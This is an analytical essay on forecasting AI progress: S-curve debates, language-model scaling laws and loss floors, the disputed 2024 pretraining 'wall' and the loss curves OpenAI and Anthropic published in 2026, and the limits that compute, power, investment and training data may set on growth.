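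Ceilings become much easier to estimate once most of the curve is visible. *Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics* (2024) fits a logistic curve to all the crude oil the United States has produced by conventional methods. The data cover 85 percent of the curve, and the estimated ceiling has a margin of error of 2.8 percent. But this ceiling applies to only one way of extracting oil, and by 2018 hydraulic fracturing had lifted total US output above its 1970 peak.

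### When a new technology takes over

Ray Kurzweil built his law of accelerating returns on such replacements. Each technology may level off, he argued, but progress as a whole keeps accelerating because a better technology takes over. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* traces this idea through his books. In computing, electromechanical machines gave way to relays, then vacuum tubes, individual transistors and finally chips. Kurzweil expected another kind of device to follow when chips reached their limits.

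A series of S-curves can add up to exponential growth, but only if successors keep arriving on time. If each new technology has a ceiling 100 times higher than the last and one takes over every 20 years, performance grows by an average of 26 percent a year. If the next one takes 40 years to take over, average growth over that period drops to 12 percent. Kurzweil's examples show that successors have often arrived, but not that one always will. Jet engines replaced propellers on long routes, but supersonic airliners did not replace the 707 and its descendants. In matrix multiplication, a new method ended decades of near-stagnation in the autumn of 2026, but in November of that year OpenAI proved that no later method can lower the exponent below 9/4.

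Theodore Modis, who has long studied S-curves, argues the opposite in *There Will Be No Singularity* (2011). He says that every exponential in a real growth process is part of some logistic curve. Kurzweil writes of a "knee" where exponential growth starts to look explosive. Modis places this knee at no more than about 13 percent of the curve's ceiling, which would leave room for roughly an eightfold increase.

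This argument is circular. An exponential curve has no natural knee, because the place where it appears to turn upward depends on the scale of the chart. Modis places the knee where growth falls behind an exponential, but a forecaster who has not yet seen growth slow cannot know whether the technology is at 13 percent of its ceiling or 0.1 percent.

Modis also tested his view against events. In 2002 he forecast that change in people's lives was about to stop accelerating. About twenty years later, he reported in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* that an exponential trend would have produced major milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that he had seen none. His logistic curve put the next milestone around 2033, possibly a cluster of advances in AI, robotics and other fields. Checking forecasts against events is fairer than arguing over the shape of curves, but the result depends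 heavily on what counts as a milestone. Someone who counted the neural networks of the 2010s could have reached a different conclusion.

### Which trends get remembered

*Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity Is Near* includes the complaint that Kurzweil picked favorable examples and ignored technologies that broke his law. The complaint comes without examples, but airliner speeds and American reactor costs would both qualify. Survivorship bias is a more general problem, because a trend that ends after five years seldom becomes famous enough to be called a law.

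Even famous laws can overstate how fast a technology improves over its full record. Under Kryder's law, the storage density of hard drives doubles every 13 months, but Sood and colleagues found that magnetic storage took 28 months to double over the period they studied. Only two of their 25 technologies, fiber optics and wireless data transfer, improved at close to the pace of Moore's law or faster.

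Large samples reduce this problem but don't remove it. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies but dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear power, crude oil and corn. They judged this from each technology's whole record, so they could have dropped one that improved early and then stalled. Someone forecasting in the middle of a trend does not know whether the technology will end up among those kept or those dropped, so the risk of a plateau is probably higher than their error bands indicate.

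The sample is also less varied than its size suggests, since 39 of the 53 remaining technologies are chemicals or metals. Many of these records come from a 1972 Boston Consulting Group book, so they stop before the 1973 oil crisis, which raised costs across the chemical industry.

### How long trends last and how they end

These datasets are a poor guide to how long trends last, because many records end when the source stopped collecting data rather than when the trend ended. A few well-documented cases at least show the range of durations.

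| Measure | Period of steady improvement | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Airliner cruising speed | 1919–1958 | Stopped rising because of drag and fuel costs |
| Processor clock speed | Early 1970s to mid-2000s | Nearly stopped rising because of leakage and heat |
| Cost of building coal plants | Early 1900s to about 1980 | Costs rose |
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2022 | Still rising, though density grew more slowly |
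| Price of solar panels | Since 1958 | Still falling over the long run |

Coal power also shows how one part of a technology can stop the whole from improving. Farmer and Lafond note that the price of coal has shown no long-term trend in 150 years and that fuel makes up about 40 percent of the cost of coal-fired electricity. If everything else became free but plants burned as much coal as before, the electricity would still cost about 40 percent as much as it does now. Even an implausibly large gain in plant efficiency would only halve the fuel bill.

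When a technology has improved steadily and its industry is still growing, the best simple forecast is that it will keep improving at about the same rate for the next five to ten years, with a wide error band. Over 20 years, the trend is still a useful starting point, but a forecaster should allow for a modest slowdown and a real chance of a plateau.

The same records cannot show that these trends will continue forever, because they cover only a few decades. Some of the trends give absurd results when extended far enough. If solar panels kept getting cheaper at the rate in Farmer and Lafond's forecast for a century after 2013, a 500-watt panel would cost about two cents, less than the glass in it.

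How well this evidence applies to AI depends on what we want to forecast. Farmer and Lafond used unit cost because they had the data and could compare it across technologies. The price of a given amount of computing is a similar measure, so their results should apply to it fairly well. A model's ability, however, has no natural unit, and a trend in test scores may partly reflect how people chose and combined the tests.

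## The predicted wall in language-model pretraining and the gains of 2026

Pretraining loss avoids part of this problem because nobody has to choose or weight tasks to measure it. The loss depends only on the probabilities a model gives to text it has not seen. It also follows a fairly simple formula that includes an asymptote. In late 2024 many people concluded that language models were close to the point where larger training runs stop bringing worthwhile improvements.

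### A formula with a floor

Jared Kaplan, who later co-founded Anthropic, and his colleagues published the first well-known scaling laws for language models in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's loss, a measure of its error in predicting text, to its size, its training data and the computing power used. They found that loss fell as a power law in each of the three. The exponent for computing power was only about 0.05, so halving the loss would take about a million times (2²⁰) as much of it. Their basic formulas set no lower limit on loss, though they noted that the trend would have to level off because text is not perfectly predictable.

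Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind put the floor into the formula in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), after training more than 400 models:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The second term is the loss due to the model being too small, and the third is the loss due to too little training text. E is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model trained on endless text. Some loss has to remain because someone who has written "I really like" could reasonably continue with "chocolate" or "trains".

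Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E at 1.69, A at 406, B at 411, α at 0.34 and β at 0.28. For their own model, Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives

1.690 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.936

Only the second and third terms can shrink. Halving the second takes 2^(1/0.34), or about 7.7, times as many parameters, and halving the third takes 2^(1/0.28), or about 11.9, times as many tokens. Training compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so halving both terms takes roughly 90 times as much.

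| Computing, relative to Chinchilla | Loss | Distance above the floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.94 | 0.25 |
| 90 | 1.81 | 0.12 |
| 8,300 | 1.75 | 0.06 |
| 760,000 | 1.72 | 0.03 |

The floor is much less certain than the table suggests. In 2024 Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed the data from one of Hoffmann's charts and fitted the formula again. They got a floor of about 1.82, and with their exponents, halving the loss above the floor takes about 50 times the compute instead of 90. Refitting data from the same experiments thus moved the floor by half the gap between Chinchilla's loss and the original floor.

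The formula also holds only for a fixed way of training. Better methods reach the same loss with less computing. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* compared 231 models and found that the computing needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, better methods alone would be equivalent to a 90-fold increase in computing in a little over four years. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates a faster decline in the computing needed for a given ability, severalfold a year and possibly tenfold.

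### Why a small fall in loss can matter so much

OpenAI lowered the loss on its own test from about 0.91 with GPT-4 to 0.76 with the best model it had by November 2026. A loss of 0.91 means that the model gives the correct next token a probability of about 40 percent (a geometric average), and 0.76 means about 47 percent. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the newer model makes a 100-token passage on average e¹⁵, or about 3 million, times more probable.

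The average loss also doesn't show which tokens a model has improved on. Most tokens in a program or an essay are easy to predict, such as a closing bracket or the second half of a common phrase. Suppose one token in every hundred depends on a step of reasoning, and a new model raises the probability of predicting that token correctly from 1 percent to 50 percent. The loss on that token falls by 3.9, but the average falls by only 0.039.

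Long tasks magnify small gains further. A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time completes about 0.5 percent of 50-step tasks without an error. At 99 percent per step, it completes about 61 percent. Models can correct some of their mistakes, so the real difference is probably smaller.

Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* summarizes a more general explanation from OpenAI's researchers. Predicting text well is equivalent to compressing it, and a model can compress unseen text only if it has learned some of the structure behind it. This makes it plausible that lower loss brings greater ability, but it doesn't show which abilities will appear or when. Kaplan calls loss an excellent tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase, replied to OpenAI's chart that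 nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.

### The wall of 2024 and 2025

On November 9, 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Some employees thought Orion was no better than its predecessor at coding. Two days later Reuters quoted Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, as saying the results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Bloomberg then reported that Google and Anthropic were also getting smaller gains than they had hoped for.

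Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had written an essay called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in 2022, took the reports as confirmation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted "there is no wall." Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, thought scaling would probably continue but admitted he couldn't be sure.

Sutskever's claim was narrower than the headlines suggested. In a talk that December, he said that pretraining as people knew it would end because computing power was growing but the supply of human text was not, since there is only one internet. He expected other methods to take over, including data generated by models and more computing power when models answer questions. Many readers took this as a prediction about AI as a whole.

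OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It solved 37 percent of competition mathematics problems, compared with 9 percent for GPT-4o. But o3-mini, a small model that OpenAI had trained to reason with reinforcement learning, solved 87 percent. GPT-4.5 also recalled facts better than GPT-4o, answering 63 percent of short factual questions correctly, compared with 38 percent. It cost developers 30 times as much as GPT-4o per input token and 15 times as much per output token. In April OpenAI announced that it would withdraw the model from its service for developers.

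GPT-4.5 did succeed, though, at lowering loss, the prediction error that pretraining aims to reduce. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that its loss was close to that of GPT-5.5, a model from 2026. Cost held GPT-4.5 back, much as it held back Concorde. The larger training run produced a real improvement, but at a price few customers would pay, and reinforcement learning offered bigger gains for less money.

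GPT-5 followed in August 2025. Altman had compared using it to talking to an expert with a doctorate in any subject, but many users found it only modestly better than what they already had. Marcus called it overdue, overhyped and underwhelming. The New Yorker ran an article titled "What If A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?"

GPT-5 was a poor test of scaling, however. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* estimated that OpenAI had used less compute to train it than its predecessor. OpenAI's models also kept improving after GPT-5. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025), the model released that December matched or beat professionals in 70.9 percent of comparisons on well-specified office tasks, compared with 38.8 percent for GPT-5. On ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, it scored 52.9 percent, compared with 17.6 percent for the model released a month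 earlier, though GPT-5.2's loss was still close to GPT-4's.

Not every developer had the same trouble. When Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, Oriol Vinyals, one of the project's leaders, credited better pretraining for much of the gain and said he saw no walls in sight. Developers have an interest in saying so, and until late 2026 outsiders had no loss figures for checking such statements.

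### The loss curves of OpenAI and Anthropic

On November 22, 2026, Pachocki published OpenAI's loss for 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5. OpenAI measures this loss on code from its own codebase that it keeps out of training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that the company had tracked the measure privately since at least 2019. In *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes*, Aubard (2026) estimates from the chart that the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for an unnamed internal model. GPT-4o, from 2024, had a loss of about 0.904.

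Cotra, Denain and Tom Cunningham fitted two straight lines to these points, leaving out the internal model. The loss fell by 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. A fall of 0.1 would take four and a half years at the first rate and less than eight months at the second. Thirteen points allow only a rough estimate of a change in slope, and METR, where all three work, later put the speed-up at four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

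The first line also averages two quite different periods. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 by about 0.08, slightly more than the line's total fall up to February 2026. The curve then stayed flat for a long time, apart from GPT-4.5. OpenAI's curve therefore looks more like a staircase with one very long step than a slow decline that suddenly steepened, and a forecaster should hesitate before extending either line.

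Anthropic published its own curve on December 4. It also appears to fall faster in 2026, but the acceleration is less clear than in OpenAI's curve, as METR notes in an update reported by Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). This is partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies test on different text, so their loss levels aren't directly comparable. The shapes of the curves are more informative, and Anthropic's shows no long plateau of the kind people had inferred from OpenAI's products.

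If lower loss makes models more capable, capability scores should have started rising faster at about the same time. METR found no such speedup in the Epoch Capabilities Index or in a similar index of its own. (In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* found a speedup in three of four measures but traced it to reasoning models.) On December 5, three METR researchers suggested an explanation, which METR treats as a hypothesis. Reasoning models write out many intermediate tokens before they answer, and models may differ in how much they gain from doing so. OpenAI could have made its models better at using these tokens while their loss was flat, then lowered the loss while that skill improved less.

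### Could the fall be an artefact?

The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's chart comes partly from how the company took its measurements. One of his objections is that newer models train on more code, which makes them better at predicting code but not necessarily at anything else.

Some evidence points against this. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the loss of models whose parameters anyone can download on web pages, code and a mixture of other text. Losses on the three kinds of text were closely correlated, and his main result barely depended on which one he used. But none of these models were OpenAI's, so OpenAI could still be an exception.

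Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens, and it is unclear whether the chart corrects for this. Suppose the old method cuts a piece of code into 250 tokens and the new one into 230. A model that predicts the code exactly as well as before has the same total loss spread over fewer tokens, so its average loss per token rises from 0.91 to 0.99. That would cancel an improvement as large as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. An uncorrected change in 2024 could therefore have made the flat stretch look flatter than it was, but it could not have produced a fall two years later.

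OpenAI also acknowledges that its test set is small. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, thinks the fall could be an artefact but doubts it. Anthropic's curve, measured on different text, shows a weaker change in the same direction, which makes a pure artefact less likely.

Future loss curves may be harder to trust. If developers agree to limits based on loss, they will have a reason to make their models look worse than they are. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme case of a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. It would assign zero probability to every word containing a Z, so its loss would be infinite.

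### Catching up after two years

In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) offers the least dramatic explanation for the gains of 2026, arguing that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years and then applied two years of ordinary research all at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, in much the same way. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months, so the five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra would leave time for one or two larger runs, possibly overlapping. gw does not claim to have proved this explanation, but thinks others should have to beat it.

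GPT-4.5 was a larger run, so OpenAI had not stopped scaling altogether. But GPT-5.5 had about the same loss as GPT-4.5, so the first few months of the 2026 decline in loss only brought OpenAI's main models back to a level it had already reached in February 2025. The models after GPT-5.5 were the first to improve on that level.

Scaling laws also make a sudden catch-up plausible. Nobody knows the floor for OpenAI's test, and Pachocki himself lists this as a weakness of the measure. The table shows how much more computing, or how much better methods, a fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would take if Hoffmann's exponents applied to the test.

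| Assumed floor | Increase in effective computing needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3-fold |
| 0.5 | 19-fold |
| 0.6 | 74-fold |
| 0.7 | 3,500-fold |

If the computing needed for a given loss halves every eight months, four years of better methods reduce it by a factor of 64. With a floor of 0.6 or lower, OpenAI could have got most of the way from GPT-4 to its best model of 2026 at the normal rate of improvement, without larger machines. The flat stretch would then need explaining, rather than the fall. With a floor of 0.7, the normal rate of improvement would not be enough unless the company also used vastly more computing.

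Larsen and colleagues describe the same mechanism in discussing limits on AI. If developers cannot train models below a certain loss but keep finding better methods, the unused methods accumulate, and developers can catch up very quickly once the limit ends. Failed or postponed training runs would have a similar effect. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* adds a reason the jump might be especially sharp. Many past improvements lowered the loss by more in large runs than in small ones, so a company that postpones its large runs doesn't see the full value of what its researchers have found.

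### New methods, better data and help from AI

OpenAI may also have found something new. It has not said what changed, so the best evidence is from studies of what caused earlier gains. Patel and Han found a 12.0-fold improvement from better data and a 3.7-fold improvement from better models. If the two factors multiply, data accounts for about two-thirds of the combined gain on a logarithmic scale.

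Cleaner text and a better mixture of subjects come from many small decisions, and Raschka expects further progress from fairly dull work such as deciding how much code to include. These improvements can continue for a long time without a breakthrough. But they have a limit that new designs may not have, because a developer can filter out the bad text only once.

AI may also have sped up the research itself, which would be more consequential. The timing fits, since OpenAI's models were doing much more of the company's programming by 2026, but it fits a catch-up equally well. Lorica reports that Pachocki expects a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them. That sounds more like a forecast than an account of what had already happened.

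Anthropic's curve is the best available check on these explanations. A backlog at OpenAI should affect only OpenAI, while new methods that spread between companies, or AI assistance available to both, should affect both. The weaker acceleration at Anthropic suggests that catching up explains a good part of the fall in OpenAI's loss, but probably not all of it. A backlog runs out, so if catching up was the main cause, OpenAI's loss should soon fall more slowly again. If it keeps falling by 0.15 a year through 2027, that explanation will be hard to defend. A deliberate halt could confuse the test, and OpenAI's leaders say that the company already paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September 2026.

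### How much would a wall in pretraining matter?

OpenAI's figures show that pretraining was improving quickly, so the Stanford panel that saw scaling reaching its limits was wrong if it meant that the gains had already stopped. It may still be right about how much computing further gains require. The chart plots loss against time, and Raschka would like to see it plotted against computing. Without that, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much computing the 2026 drop in loss required, and the scaling laws give every reason to expect each further step to require more than the last.

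Even if progress in pretraining had stopped completely, the models would still have improved, as the gap in ability between GPT-4o and o3 shows. Most of that gap had already appeared with o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which had nearly the same loss as GPT-4o but scored 142.5 on the capability scale Kaplan used, compared with 127 for GPT-4o.

Ivanov tried to measure this effect by fitting the Epoch Capabilities Index scores of 19 reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, to their release dates and the loss of their underlying pretrained models. Among models with equal loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best downloadable models overall. So about 52 percent of the progress would have happened without any improvement in pretraining (confidence interval 35 to 75 percent).

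If this held for the leading companies too, a wall in pretraining would roughly halve the pace of progress. Ivanov is not sure it would hold, because his models come from the first year and a half in which most developers used large-scale reinforcement learning, when the easiest gains from it were still available. Larsen and colleagues think existing pretrained models may be good enough that later training alone could produce an AI better at AI research than any human. But reinforcement learning may work well only while the pretrained models it builds on keep improving, and no developer has yet held pretraining fixed long enough to find out.

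## The inputs AI progress depends on

Pretraining and reinforcement learning both need chips, electricity, money and data, and AI progress would slow if the supply of these inputs stopped growing.

So far the supply of computing has grown very quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the computing used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and the cost of training them 3.5-fold a year. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that such spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

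The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Training runs can grow faster than the supply of chips only by taking a larger share of it, which can't continue forever.

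### How many years of growth are left

If an input is at a fraction *s* of some bound and grows by a factor *g* each year, it reaches the bound after ln(1/*s*)/ln(*g*) years. The table gives this time for five inputs.

| Input | Latest level | Growth per year | Bound | Years left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI investment | 1% of world output (2026) | 1.6-fold | 5% of world output | 3.4 |
| AI data centers' share of chip revenue | 36.5% (2026) | 1.3-fold | 100% | 3.4 |
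| Power for all AI data centers | 30 GW (end of 2025) | 2.1-fold | 477 GW, average US generation in 2023 | 3.7 |
| Power at the largest site | about 1 GW (2026) | 2.3-fold | 10 GW | 2.8 |
| Largest training run's share of installed AI computing | 2.5% (2025) | 2-fold | 50% | 4.3 |

The investment figure comes from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Its growth rate comes from Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*, which forecasts that nine large cloud companies will spend $957 billion in 2026 and 60 percent more in 2027. Gartner (2026) expects chip industry revenue to grow by 19 percent in 2027, so if spending on AI chips grew by 60 percent, the AI share of that revenue would rise 1.3-fold. The figure of 30 gigawatts (GW) comes from Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. The growth rate for power is calculated from a tripling of AI computing in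 2025 and a 40 percent yearly gain in energy efficiency. The last row starts from the 2.5 percent share in Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* and assumes that training runs keep growing fivefold and installed computing 2.5-fold.

All five inputs reach their bounds in 2029 or 2030. The bounds are somewhat arbitrary, but raising them would not add much time, because the inputs grow exponentially. Raising the bound on investment from 5 to 10 percent of world output would add only a year and a half. Even a bound of 25 percent, roughly the share the world now invests in everything, would be reached in less than seven years.

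The leading developers may have to slow down earlier. OpenAI and Anthropic used perhaps 15 to 20 percent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. If they quadruple their computing every year while the world's triples, they will have about 80 percent within five years. After that, their computing could grow only as fast as chip production. Epoch AI calculates that sustaining fourfold growth would require investment to more than double every year, which it considers feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. It expects growth in computing to slow, but not to stop suddenly.

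Spending figures already overstate the growth in physical supply because prices are rising. Microsoft raised its planned investment for 2026 to $190 billion, and about $25 billion of that is due to higher component prices, according to TrendForce's *North American AI Data Center Expansion Drives 2026 CapEx of Top Nine* (2026). The hourly rental price of an AI chip rose about 30 percent in the first months of the year.

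People in the industry disagree about whether money will run out before the other inputs. The Information describes capital as the main bottleneck, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* found that investment by five large technology companies was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. But Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt raised for Anthropic's expansion, an expansion the company announced when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Most of the lenders had a guarantee from an established supplier, Broadcom or Google. Without a guarantee, investors charged 8.5 percent interest on $4.5 billion lent for chips, compared with 5.75 percent on the largest guaranteed loan.

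That is good evidence that lenders will finance growth well beyond what a developer earns. But the evidence comes from one company during a boom, and the guarantees mean a fall in demand for AI would hurt the suppliers as well as the developer.

### The 2024 forecast and what happened next

In August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* examined whether training runs could keep growing fourfold a year. It estimated the largest run that each of four constraints would allow on its own, and concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations, about 10,000 times as many as GPT-4's, would probably be feasible by 2030.

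| Constraint | Largest run possible by 2030 (operations) |
|---|---|
| Power | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² |

Latency is the least familiar constraint. A model learns from its training text in batches, and it has to finish one batch before starting the next. Each batch takes a minimum amount of time because signals must pass through every layer of the network and between chips. A training run that must finish within nine months can therefore process only a limited number of batches, and making them larger helps only up to a point.

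Power for data centers has grown faster than Epoch AI assumed. Its central estimate was that about 30 GW would be available for AI data centers in the United States by 2030, and AI data centers worldwide reached that total at the end of 2025. TrendForce expects the capacity of all the world's data centers to grow by 29 percent in 2026, close to the top of the 10 to 30 percent range that Epoch AI considered achievable in the United States. Epoch AI expected in 2024 that power would be the first constraint to take effect, but by December 2025 it was arguing that power was less of a bottleneck than most people thought.

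Chips are also ahead of the forecast. Epoch AI's median projection was that by 2030 there would be enough chips for one training run to use the equivalent of 100 million H100s. Chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million by the end of 2025. If that total kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would reach about 2 billion by the end of 2030, and a run of the projected size would need only a twentieth of it. But Epoch AI was right to worry about memory. Fast memory now makes up 63 percent of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

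It is harder to tell whether training runs have kept pace, because developers publish little about their newest models. The largest run with a public estimate is Grok 4's, from July 2025, which Epoch AI puts at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. To reach 2 × 10²⁹ by mid-2030, the largest runs would have to grow 3.3-fold a year, which is well below the recent trend.

An engineering problem could still slow the growth of training runs. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* warns that in runs beyond about 2 × 10²⁸ operations, chips start to lose time waiting for data from one another. That is 40 times the size of Grok 4's run, or a little over two years of growth at the recent rate. Training on much larger batches of data might solve the problem.

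Construction time may also slow the growth of computing. A developer that quadruples its computing every year and needs two years to build a data center must order 16 times its current capacity today. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts that longer projects will slow growth for this reason, and gives Meta's Hyperion site as an example, with completion expected in late 2029 or 2030. But Epoch AI now expects Hyperion to have more than twice the computing capacity of today's largest site by January 2028, so builders have sped up at least some of these projects.

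### The supply of human text

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the indexed web held about 500 trillion tokens of unique text. It put the text in collections already compiled at 100 trillion tokens, and the total including private text at 3,000 trillion. The largest known training sets had about 15 trillion.

The supply of text lasts longer than this gap suggests, because developers get the most from their computing when they enlarge the model and its training text in proportion. Using 30 times as much text therefore means training a model 30 times as large, which takes 900 times as much computing. The whole indexed web would support a training run of about 8 × 10²⁸ operations. If the computing used for training grows fivefold a year from Grok 4's level, developers would reach that size in late 2028.

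Much of the web is not worth training on, though. If developers discard 80 percent of it, the largest possible run shrinks 25-fold, to about 3 × 10²⁷ operations, and the same trend would have reached that size in the autumn of 2026. This fits the Stanford panel's view that high-quality data was already running short. A commenter in *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* thinks the supply of text is plausibly a problem at 2026 levels of computing and probably a serious one by 2028 to 2030.

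Developers can train on the same text several times, but repeated text is less useful than new text. Even if it were equally useful, training on everything four times would allow runs 16 times as large and postpone the data shortage by less than two years. Epoch AI thought images, video and audio might triple the supply of data, but there was little research on whether they improve a model's language ability.

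Synthetic data, which models generate themselves, could help more. It works best where checking an answer is easier than producing one. For example, a model can write a thousand programs, run them all and keep those that pass their tests. Epoch AI estimated that generating a full training set this way would take about as much computing as the training itself. If the computing used for training grows fivefold a year, doubling the requirement amounts to a delay of about five months. The estimate was speculative, since no one had yet tried this at full scale in pretraining. Where the checks are unreliable, the model is also trained on the mistakes they miss.

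Reinforcement learning also reduces the need for text, because the model generates its own examples by attempting automatically scored tasks. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI argues that human-provided data could therefore grow much more slowly than its recent rate of 2.7-fold a year. The sharp fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026 suggests that a shortage of text had not yet stopped progress. OpenAI has not said how much of its training data was synthetic, so it is unclear which of these remedies was responsible.

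### Were the gains bought with computing that cannot keep growing?

A developer pays once to train a model but pays to run it every time someone uses it. An expert quoted in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* said that ten times as much use costs the provider roughly ten times as much. Reasoning models raise this cost further because they generate intermediate tokens.

Toby Ord suspects that recent gains depended on increases in computing that can't be repeated. In October 2025 he estimated that developers had scaled up reinforcement learning about a million-fold while at most doubling the total cost of training, which was possible only because they had started from almost nothing. If pretraining costs $100 million and reinforcement learning $100, a million-fold increase in reinforcement learning brings the total to $200 million. From there, a tenfold increase would bring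 the total to $1.1 billion, and a million-fold increase would cost $100 trillion, nearly the world's annual output.

The arithmetic is sound, so the computing used for reinforcement learning can no longer grow much faster than total computing. How much this slows progress depends on how much of the earlier progress came from increasing scale alone. Models did keep improving in the year after Ord's estimate.

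Ord is also concerned about the cost of running models. He found that the hourly cost of some models on long tasks was approaching that of a human worker. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* disputes that this kind of spending explains most of the gains. A commenter there suggests comparing how fast cost per task and task length double. If a model takes on tasks twice as long and costs twice as much to run, its cost relative to a human worker stays the same, so the trend would become unaffordable only if cost grew faster than task length.

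Two other pieces of evidence support Redwood's conclusion. First, the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level, according to Epoch AI. A result that costs $1,000 when first achieved should therefore cost at most about $110 a year later. Second, in METR's tests, GPT-4o could not get beyond tasks that take a person about 10 minutes, however many tokens it used, while GPT-5 got past two hours. Most of that difference must have come from better training. The hardest tasks may still get more expensive each year, because the falling prices are for performance that models have already reached.

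### What slower growth in computing would do

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models how slower growth in computing power would affect AI's abilities. It measures ability by time horizon, the length of task an AI completes at a given success rate, based on how long the task takes a human. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon for a 50 percent success rate doubled about every seven months.

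In their model, a longer time horizon comes from more training computing or better algorithms, and researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which also take computing. In the long run this gives

horizon growth = k × (growth in training computing + (λ/β) × growth in experimental computing)

where k is a constant, λ measures how much additional experiments speed up research, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, as it does in Bloom's formula. If both kinds of computing grow half as fast, the time horizon also grows half as fast.

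Whitfill and colleagues then used OpenAI's own spending projections, which imply slower growth from about 2028. The first AI able to complete one-month tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. The delay is seven years for an 80 percent success rate. The projections date from before the surge in AI companies' revenue in 2026, so the slowdown may start later or be milder. They tested one part of their model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ mainly in size. Time horizon rose with computing roughly as their model requires, but the gains leveled off somewhat among the largest language models.

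The forecast depends most on the assumption that developing better algorithms requires more computing. Suppose training computing grows fourfold a year and better algorithms have the same effect as a further 3.5-fold increase. If growth in computing drops to twofold and progress in algorithms slows in proportion, the time horizon doubles every 14 months instead of every seven. If algorithms keep improving at their old rate, it doubles about every nine and a half months.

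Some evidence supports the assumption, because researchers who can't afford large training runs may miss the kind of improvement Forethought described, which helps mainly at large scale. But Whitfill and colleagues admit that the assumption is open to dispute, and show that the slowdown would be milder if the amount of research labor also mattered and kept growing. AI could supply much of that labor, unless a shortage of computing power limits automated research too.

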